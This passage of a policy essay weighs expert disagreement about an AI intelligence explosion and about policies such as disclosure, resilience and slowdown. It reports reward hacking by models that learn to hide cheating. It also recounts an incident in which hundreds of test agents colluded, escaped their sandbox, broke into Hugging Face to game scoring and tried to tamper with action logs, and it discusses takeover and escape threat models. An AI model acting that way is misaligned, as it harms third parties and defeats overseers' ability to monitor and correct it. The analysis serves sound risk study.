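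By contrast, Mowshowitz wrote in November that there was a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI system able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027. Such a system might not meet the panel's definition of AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the definition alone can't explain a gap of two decades. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's surprises. The institute itself has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Officials should therefore not treat 2050 as a neutral midpoint between the two sides.

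### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. The later stages take longer because people have to reorganise their work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. On this view, society will have time to adapt even if capabilities improve quickly.

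In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, Narayanan extended this argument to an intelligence explosion inside a company, even though a developer can use its own software at once. He wrote that handing tasks to AI differs from fully automating them, and that automating tasks differs from automating the whole process they belong to. He added that even automating the whole process does not guarantee faster progress, let alone progress that sustains itself.

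Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and he says they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in AI research, with companies giving AI any task they can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He also warns that researchers who rely on similar models may converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances no faster.

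The precedent has a weakness, because METR's estimate for Anthropic is about how fast models improve, which is closer to a result than a count of code is. Narayanan's argument is compatible with that pace doubling, but it would be hard to defend if the pace kept rising as people did less of the work.

Narayanan considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping control, and thinks the balance could break if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people. He calls regulating such a loop more important and tractable than limiting computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, summarises a 2024 essay as arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

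### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, speaking for himself. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could not stop them.

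His estimates have risen. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that takeover within a year looked more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk. The two statements may not describe quite the same event, so the size of the rise is approximate. He also told Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three if developers didn't slow down. He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the chance of takeover roughly 50% over a longer period.

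Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can measure these probabilities. In the transcript he and Wiblin published, he says that the probabilities are not based on a quantitative model or a comparable set of past events, and that any number is a subjective opinion. But he treats the risk as urgent and argues for slowing down now.

The first of his two main arguments is that AI research could soon speed up as mathematics did. He thinks AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. He also cited a test of AI systems on freelance projects that take a person about ten hours. The share of acceptable work rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. Such results, along with METR's report, raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he called the data low-confidence. BetaKit's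 *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded AI research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

Others disagree about how good the comparison is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out both sides. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, in which great persistence leads to many fairly easy discoveries. The technologist Ramez Naam answers that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.

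The second part of Christiano's case is about training. He argues that developers reward high scores, that models increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it. His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take control of everything.

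Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by contrast, sees little evidence that the agents in the incident acted of their own volition, though it agrees that such software can do terrible damage. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI. Whether the agents "wanted" anything may matter less to a regulator than how far such behaviour could spread and whether people could stop it. Mowshowitz suspects that many doubters disagree with Christiano on this point, because they don't believe a similar incident with a much more capable model would be hard to recover from.

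### Where the two views predict different things

The clearest test is how the pace of research changes as AI takes over more tasks. Narayanan would look right if progress sped up only moderately as the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from August's 26% towards 100%. Christiano would look right if each round of automation made the next come sooner, after accounting for growth in chips and staff. The hours people still spend on the work between tasks would give an earlier indication, because Christiano's account implies they should shrink, while Narayanan's implies they should remain necessary.

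Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slow adoption in offices and hospitals would support Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and economic growth, but it would be weak evidence against Christiano's fear. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

Waiting to see whether Christiano's forecast comes true is also a poor test. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, so he thinks it probably won't arrive in that time. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. If developers didn't slow down and the year passed without superintelligence, the odds favouring Christiano's forecast over the sceptic's would fall by only about a third. If superintelligence did appear, the evidence for his forecast would be strong but too late to be useful. Officials need to look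 at earlier signs on which the two sides expect different results, such as the pace of research and how much of the work humans still do.

### Sorting the disputed points

In the list below, "soon" means within about a year, if developers share data they already have or could easily collect. "Later" means only after AI does more of the research or spreads further through the economy. "Never" means no measurement could settle the disagreement in time to guide a rule, or at all.

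| Disputed point | When measurement could settle it | What would settle it, or why nothing can |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster frontier models are improving | Soon | The same tests on successive models, including unreleased ones |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI | Soon, roughly | Comparisons of research teams with and without the newest systems |
| Whether AI can choose good research ideas as well as carry them out | Soon for short projects, later for long ones | Independent judges of AI-led projects, and whether the results hold up in large models |
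| How much human work remains when AI leads nearly every task | Later | Records of staff time as the share of AI-led work rises |
| Whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people | Later | The pace of research when computing power and staff are held steady |
| How fast AI spreads through the economy | Later | Changes in jobs, productivity and how firms organise work |
| Whether cheating by AI systems grows into resistance to human control | Later, and only in part | Tests can reveal such behaviour but can't prove it absent |
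| Whether people could regain control from a far more capable system | Never | The decisive test would be the disaster itself |
| The exact probability of a catastrophe | Never | It would happen at most once, and nobody has a set of similar cases to count |
| How much evidence should justify a costly limit | Never | This is a choice about the burden of proof |
| How much risk the benefits of AI are worth | Never | This is a choice about values |

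A regulator can act on the first three rows by asking developers for data, a request that both worried and sceptical experts have reason to support. Elected politicians should decide the questions in the last two rows. If an expert adviser decides them without saying so, by choosing a cautious or a relaxed forecast, the public will mistake a political choice for a scientific finding.

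## Why a sudden jump makes agreement harder

Some of the disagreements in the last section would persist at any speed of progress. A sudden jump, or an acceleration that produces several generations of AI systems within a few months, could create new disagreements because people would have to agree on the risk with less evidence and less time while more was at stake. This argument combines several mechanisms, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

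### What early data and current tests can show

At first an explosion looks much like a steady trend. In the worked example, software at month 9 was only about 30% ahead of the steady path. People already interpret the same real-world progress in opposite ways. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the newest models follow long-term trends and don't reflect a sudden jump. As an example, it cites an early 2025 prediction by a team of AI security researchers that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. The prediction was largely right.

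A percentage score is a poor way to detect acceleration, though. Once models reach 87%, they can gain at most 13 more points, so the curve has to flatten even if the models are improving faster than ever.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. It has no upper limit in principle, but METR needs tasks long enough to challenge the system, and in 2026 it began to run out of them. In May it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons kept doubling every four months, a system at 16 hours would be followed eight months later by one at 64 hours. If there were a jump, the later system might reach 300 hours. The existing tasks couldn't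 reliably distinguish the 64-hour system from the 300-hour one. Harder tests also take time to build, since measuring how long an expert needs for a month-long project takes a month.

Evaluators can partly get around this ceiling by combining many benchmarks, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, many people who follow the subject moved towards shorter timelines. Better data can therefore bring experts closer together even while progress is speeding up. But the assessment took METR eleven weeks and covers only one company.

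### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their newest systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. A few companies therefore hold most of the evidence that would show whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

A company also has more reason to keep such evidence secret as its research speeds up. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. He may well be right. If so, companies have the strongest reasons, both safety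 and commercial, to hide the evidence that most clearly shows how AI is accelerating research.

Even people who see the evidence may disagree about it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to conclude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed only about 15 employees and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Secrecy explains why outsiders can't resolve their dispute with the company, but not why Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain.

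### Assessments that arrive late

Scientists usually take years to reach a public consensus. They publish studies, criticise and repeat each other's work, and then ask a panel to summarise it. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worriers argued in the spring of 2023, and the peer-reviewed account appeared in 2025. The International AI Safety Report, the closest equivalent for AI to the UN climate panel's reports, appears about once a year. The 2026 edition came out in February, before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's finding about Anthropic.

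In the worked example, a yearly report that described the state of AI at month 6 would remain the latest edition until month 18. Software would double fewer than three times during that year on the steady path. It would double about nine times on the accelerating path, though the model is least reliable near the end of that period. Policymakers who relied on the report would have outdated information in both cases, but on the accelerating path it would be about systems that nobody used any more.

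Researchers can work faster. METR published its assessment on its own website without waiting for a journal, and officials can commission a review in weeks. But this speed leaves critics less time to find mistakes, and that time matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the reviewers depend on the company for access.

### Leaders, laggards and shaded assessments

A company or country may describe the risk in whatever way suits its position in the race. A leader might play down the danger to avoid new rules, or play it up because a general slowdown would preserve its lead. A laggard might exaggerate the danger of the leader's systems, or dismiss the danger to catch up. A chipmaker might also play down the danger, because it loses sales if developers build less.

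Sudden progress would strengthen these motives by making a lead more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might take or threaten pre-emptive action. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. A rival who suspects either plan has reason to distrust any safety argument made for it.

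There is much less evidence that anyone has deliberately slanted an assessment of an intelligence explosion. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR's own researchers had also expected less acceleration, so the understatement may have been an honest mistake. A regulator cannot tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one from the outside. The best evidence that people speak strategically under this kind of uncertainty comes from a laboratory experiment about climate change.

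### A game about avoiding catastrophe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) wanted to know why countries agree on the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change but then do too little to reach it. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game for real money in groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game was about the climate.

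Each player was given €11 to buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a large sum, normally €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips. Players saw each other's proposals and pledges, but neither was binding.

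In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and a player's fair share of 15 cost €6. If the others each bought 15, a player who bought none would save €6 but trigger the €15 loss. Once players trusted each other to contribute, they would therefore lose money by cheating.

The experiment had three other versions. In one, the loss was a random sum between €10 and €20. Players still had no reason to cheat, since even the smallest possible loss was bigger than the €6 they could save. In another, the loss was €15, but a computerised wheel picked the number of chips needed at random, from 100 to 200, after everyone had paid. In the last, both the loss and the number of chips needed were random.

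An unknown threshold changes the incentives. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the usual 5-cent payment. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, so the group should keep buying until it reaches 200. But the player who buys the chip gets back only 20 cents, so each player would rather someone else bought it.

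| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets and then bought about half as many chips. Only four of those 20 groups had any chance of escaping, at best one in five, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. In the two versions with a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one person bought far fewer. With an uncertain threshold, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged when the loss was fixed, and 75% did when the loss was random too. Players said afterwards that they had chosen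 their proposals partly to get others to contribute. This is shading on a small scale, among students who had no company or country to defend.

### How much uncertainty is too much

A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), which *Nature Climate Change* also published, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, then inside that range one more chip reduces each player's expected loss by €15/w. With the 5-cent payment added, an expensive chip pays for itself as long as

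15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that w can be at most 15.8. The researchers therefore predicted that groups would cooperate if the range was 10 chips wide and fail if it was 20.

The results were close to the prediction. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety and the other six had at least a 30% chance. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. The same happened with 135 to 165. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55% and 46% as the range widened, and to 18% when it ran from 100 to 200. (The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 experiment, so the follow-up probably reused them. The new evidence is in the three ranges between.)

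This suggests that scientists could restore cooperation by finding out more precisely where the danger lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this works when players get the information partway through a game. They put 240 people in Australia into groups of six and gave each player $40 to contribute over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the group target was $120, while others knew only that it was somewhere between zero and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

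The weaker warning made little difference, but the more precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that had known the target all along. At a target of $120, 70% of the groups with the precise warning would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those with no warning. With ten groups in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though it required just $22 from each player.

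### How far the experiments apply to AI

The threshold that matters for AI might be the point where automated research starts to accelerate without more people or chips, or the point where people can no longer control the systems they build. Nobody can locate either one within a narrow range, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the first is only a rough calculation. Developers and governments are therefore in something like the version of the game that players lose, where each would like the others to be careful.

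Every player in the games knew the odds exactly, so the games do not show that fast progress stops people from agreeing about risk. The players agreed about the risk and still failed, which is more discouraging for anyone who hopes that better science will be enough.

The finding that uncertainty about the damage didn't reduce cooperation may not apply to AI, because the players in that version all faced the same odds of the same loss. In the AI debate, one side expects extinction and the other expects something like the arrival of electricity. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula suggests that this difference matters. Players can cooperate despite uncertainty about where the danger lies, up to a limit that grows in proportion to the loss. If they stood to lose €150 instead of €15, they could cooperate under ten times as much uncertainty. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should therefore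 be willing to hold back despite great uncertainty about where the danger lies, while someone who expects modest harm should not. If both kinds of people run companies, the worried ones can't count on the others to hold back.

In other ways, the games make agreement look easier than it would be for AI. The players knew that a threshold existed, but many sceptics doubt that AI has one. No player gained by crossing it first, whereas a developer may hope to win the market, and a state may hope for much more. The precise warning in Hurlstone and colleagues' game also left players five rounds to act. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that real early warnings tend to come late. After a jump in AI progress, there might be no time left to act.

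Some differences are encouraging. Only a handful of companies can build frontier systems, so fewer parties need to agree and cheating would be harder to hide. Governments can also punish those who break an agreement, which the students couldn't do. Barrett and Dannenberg think that cooperation depends on enforcement when the threshold is uncertain, and they cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

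### The Hugging Face incident as a test

A frightening event could convince everyone at once, which reports and negotiations can't do. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of that idea so far.

As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and reported in late August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to work out how the test was scored.

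Nobody of note disputes these facts, but people disagree about what kind of event it was. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all frontier developers to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. Chan's paper gives a darker reading of the incident, using it to illustrate how more capable systems might escape, spread to other computers and work against human interests. Its co-authors include two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, though they may not speak for their colleagues.

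President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the slowdown. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Christiano's comparison with an attempted takeover is also hard to reconcile with the *Breakthrough Journal* sceptics' doubt that the agents acted of their own volition.

The investigators' finding about the scoring fits both readings. A sceptic can say that the agents were only trying to do well in a test and that OpenAI should have isolated them properly. Someone more worried can reply that agents don't need a sinister goal to be dangerous if hundreds of them will break into a company just for a test score. The first view supports better isolation, and the second supports slower development. More detail about what happened in July won't settle the disagreement, which is about what a much more capable system would do in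 the same position.

The shock did produce some agreement. Other organisations became more open about their own failures. Anthropic published a report in July on three real-world incidents during its cybersecurity tests, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute published one on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests. Competitors endorsed a slowdown within about two months, which would have seemed unlikely at the start of the year. But their promise carried no penalty for breaking it, and they made it while nobody knew where the danger point was. Most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game broke promises of that kind. Two months is also a long time at the current pace. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

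### When experts agreed within days

Rapid progress has sometimes brought governments together. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Agreement was easy for these five countries because they have shared intelligence for decades and none of them loses a lead by improving its defences, but they gave fast progress as their reason for acting together.

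A harder case came at the end of November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods designed to protect data against future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that, for extremely large keys, solves some of the mathematical problems behind these methods faster than any earlier method. Two official US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of this kind.

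The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, published its first assessment on 30 November, the same day the papers came out. The group concluded that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). It recommended that everyone continue moving to the new standards, and it expected researchers to improve the attack.

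Two days later, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. They also expected criminals and hostile states to gain the same capabilities, and urged government and industry to upgrade faster. The agencies did not name the affected systems, so their statement may cover more than Anthropic's papers (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). In a separate advisory the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

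Rival companies then backed the government in a joint statement. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Oracle as signatories. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, moved its own deadline for the upgrade from 2029 to 2027. Within three days of publication, specialists, companies and the US government were all recommending the upgrade.

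The same-day verdict was possible partly because several cryptographers had already had two weeks to read drafts, which Anthropic gave them on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* mentions that Anthropic released the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Even without such help, cryptographers can work quickly. When the researcher Yilei Chen claimed a much more damaging attack on lattices in April 2024, others found the error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

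The remedy also existed already. The United States and Britain were aiming to complete the move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, and Trump had signed an order in June to speed it up. People could agree to finish sooner even though they disagreed about the importance of Anthropic's result. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a remark by Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, while the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the research very significant. Kobeissi also complained that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" by letting rumours spread for days before it published anything. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites the security engineer Keegan Ryan, who said such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers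 they would need don't exist.

Speed alone doesn't prevent agreement. Experts can settle a surprising claim within days if they can see all of it, check it for themselves and already know what to do about it. An intelligence explosion would meet few of these conditions. Anthropic published its cryptographic proofs in full in the same month that it redacted most of METR's key evidence about its research. Nobody can prove that a future system will stay under control. AI also has no ready remedy like the new encryption standards, which everyone had already accepted and only had to adopt sooner.

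### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and the economist James Buchanan argued that people agree on rules more easily when a "veil of uncertainty" keeps them from predicting how the rules will affect them. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor has reason to want rules that are fair to both.

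The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose two developers are considering a limit on how fast either may scale up automated research. The limit would cost whoever turned out to be ahead $40 billion and save whoever was behind $60 billion. If each has an even chance of leading, each has an expected gain of $10 billion, and both should sign. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it refuses because signing would mean a certain loss of $40 billion. After a jump, the leader would know it was ahead and could expect its lead to grow.

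This works only if developers are fairly uncertain about who will lead. With these figures, a developer should sign only if it puts its own chance of leading below 60%. If two overconfident developers each put their chance at 70%, each expects to lose $10 billion by signing and neither signs, although they can't both be right. Secrecy makes such overconfidence more likely, because a company can see how fast its own unreleased models are improving but not its rivals', so good internal results could easily persuade it that it is ahead.

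Uncertainty about who will lead therefore makes agreement easier, while the games suggest that uncertainty about where the danger lies makes it harder. A sudden jump could remove the first kind of uncertainty overnight and leave the second in place, because a developer might learn that it was far ahead without learning how close it was to losing control. Rules that bind whoever leads are easiest to agree on while several developers still think the leader might be someone else.

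## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

Rivals can agree on rules most easily early on, when the evidence for those rules is weakest. AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this the evidence dilemma and makes no specific recommendations.

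For many AI harms, waiting at least produces evidence. Victims of AI-assisted fraud report it, and police can count the reports. An intelligence explosion might give regulators much less evidence, because at first it would look much like steady progress and companies would hold most of the data that could reveal more. Acting too early is also easier to correct than acting too late, because a parliament can eventually repeal a bad law but may not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI. Early rules are still hard to undo, and the EU needed eight months just to postpone part of its AI Act.

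### Rules that produce evidence

One option is to design the first rules to gather evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for this in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy to draw on evidence and to speed up its production. Governments would encourage developers to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They would also monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Stricter duties could follow where the findings supported them. People who distrust forecasts can support such rules, because a company can disclose facts about its product before anyone has proved it dangerous.

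Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can become an excuse to delay regulation. They cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which both called for more proof. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because developers decide what to disclose and researchers find familiar harms easier to measure. An intelligence explosion has no precedent, so a government that set a high standard of proof would probably neglect that risk.

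The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also think regulation should begin by helping people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do so, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It is harder to decide what a government should do while it waits for the results. Suppose a developer reports that AI leads 60% of its research, and nobody knows whether that is dangerous. One government might leave the company alone for another year because of the uncertainty, while another might send in evaluators and start drafting limits.

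Reporting rules impose little burden, but they can't slow developers down. More data also doesn't always bring clarity, as METR found at Anthropic.

### Resilience and open options

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of catastrophic risk, so they advise governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few suppliers, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

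People who expect much worse can also support resilience. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily, and that in the worst cases a country's survival may depend on its ability to recover. The faster move to quantum-resistant encryption is a resilience measure, since it is useful even if nobody carries out the attack Anthropic described.

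Resilience takes time to build, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption weakens their case for it. If hospitals and power companies need years to reorganise around new tools, they may also need years to adopt AI-based defences, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears. Resilience also does little about an AI takeover, the outcome Christiano fears most. It is worth funding however fast AI progresses, but it protects against less of the danger when progress is fast.

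A government can also act to keep its choices open. RAND recommends this approach, which it calls "Freedom of Action", to the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the seven strategies that RAND thinks the country might need. They include dominating AI and suppressing rivals, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verifiable global halt, and trusting markets to make AI safe. Another is a network of self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

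The best strategy depends on five things nobody knows: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress another country's programme. RAND therefore wants the United States to prepare for several possibilities at once by funding safety research, tools to monitor AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, expert regulators and emergency plans.

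Other RAND researchers have given similar advice. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) looked for "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation for a national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or hold it back.

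Some of these options could undermine each other. RAND's deterrence strategy includes destroying foreign AI programmes if necessary, and visible preparations for that could convince China that an offer of joint development was a trap. A government can also lose an option by not preparing for it. It can order a halt, for example, only if it has the means to find the computers involved and enforce the order. Clark, who co-founded an AI company, thinks current US policy mostly amounts to acceleration, and he compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

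### Slowing down while the brakes are weak

Christiano doubts that a country could let AI development run until the danger was clear and still count on being able to stop it. In the summary that accompanies his Hinton Lectures, he and Wiblin argue for slowing down now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for people to brake when it matters most. The third lecture covers what this would involve, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

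Theft is a large part of the argument. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. He wants developers to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect those techniques and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Mowshowitz agrees that theft would be disastrous, because the careful company would be in a close race with someone less able to proceed safely, and stopping would be too risky. He thinks no company could stop a determined state from stealing a model that runs on cloud computers around the world, though it would have some chance of protecting a model it kept in-house.

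Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice a problem in time. Even if they did, a shutdown might be chaotic. In his second lecture, Christiano said that an AI system resisting control could leave people unsure whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks and from progress in making it safe. A country could have excellent evaluators and still be unable to stop anyone. Christiano thinks all three abilities are weak, but that restraint can give people time to improve the other two.

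Companies are unlikely to hold back on their own. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first even if all would prefer a slower race. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

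In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown milder than a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants risk prevention to have time to keep up, though he expects that progress will still seem fast. In a second essay on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely.

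Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

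Much of this dispute is about how long the safety work will take. American companies might be able to slow down and still stay ahead if it takes a year or two, but not on their own if it takes ten. According to BetaKit, Christiano acknowledges that it is also risky not to use AI while other companies and countries do. A slowdown also doesn't create safeguards by itself. If developers went six months without improving their security, they would be just as exposed as before and have less time left.

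### What can wait for better AI

Officials can't prepare for everything at once, so they need to know which decisions they can postpone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against postponing a problem that will arrive before AI can help with it, or one that people can deal with only while an opportunity lasts. They therefore don't think that keeping AI under control is the only problem that needs work now. But they accept that some problems can be left for a superintelligent system that does what people want. Someone who searches by hand for new drugs today, for example, may soon find that AI has made the effort redundant.

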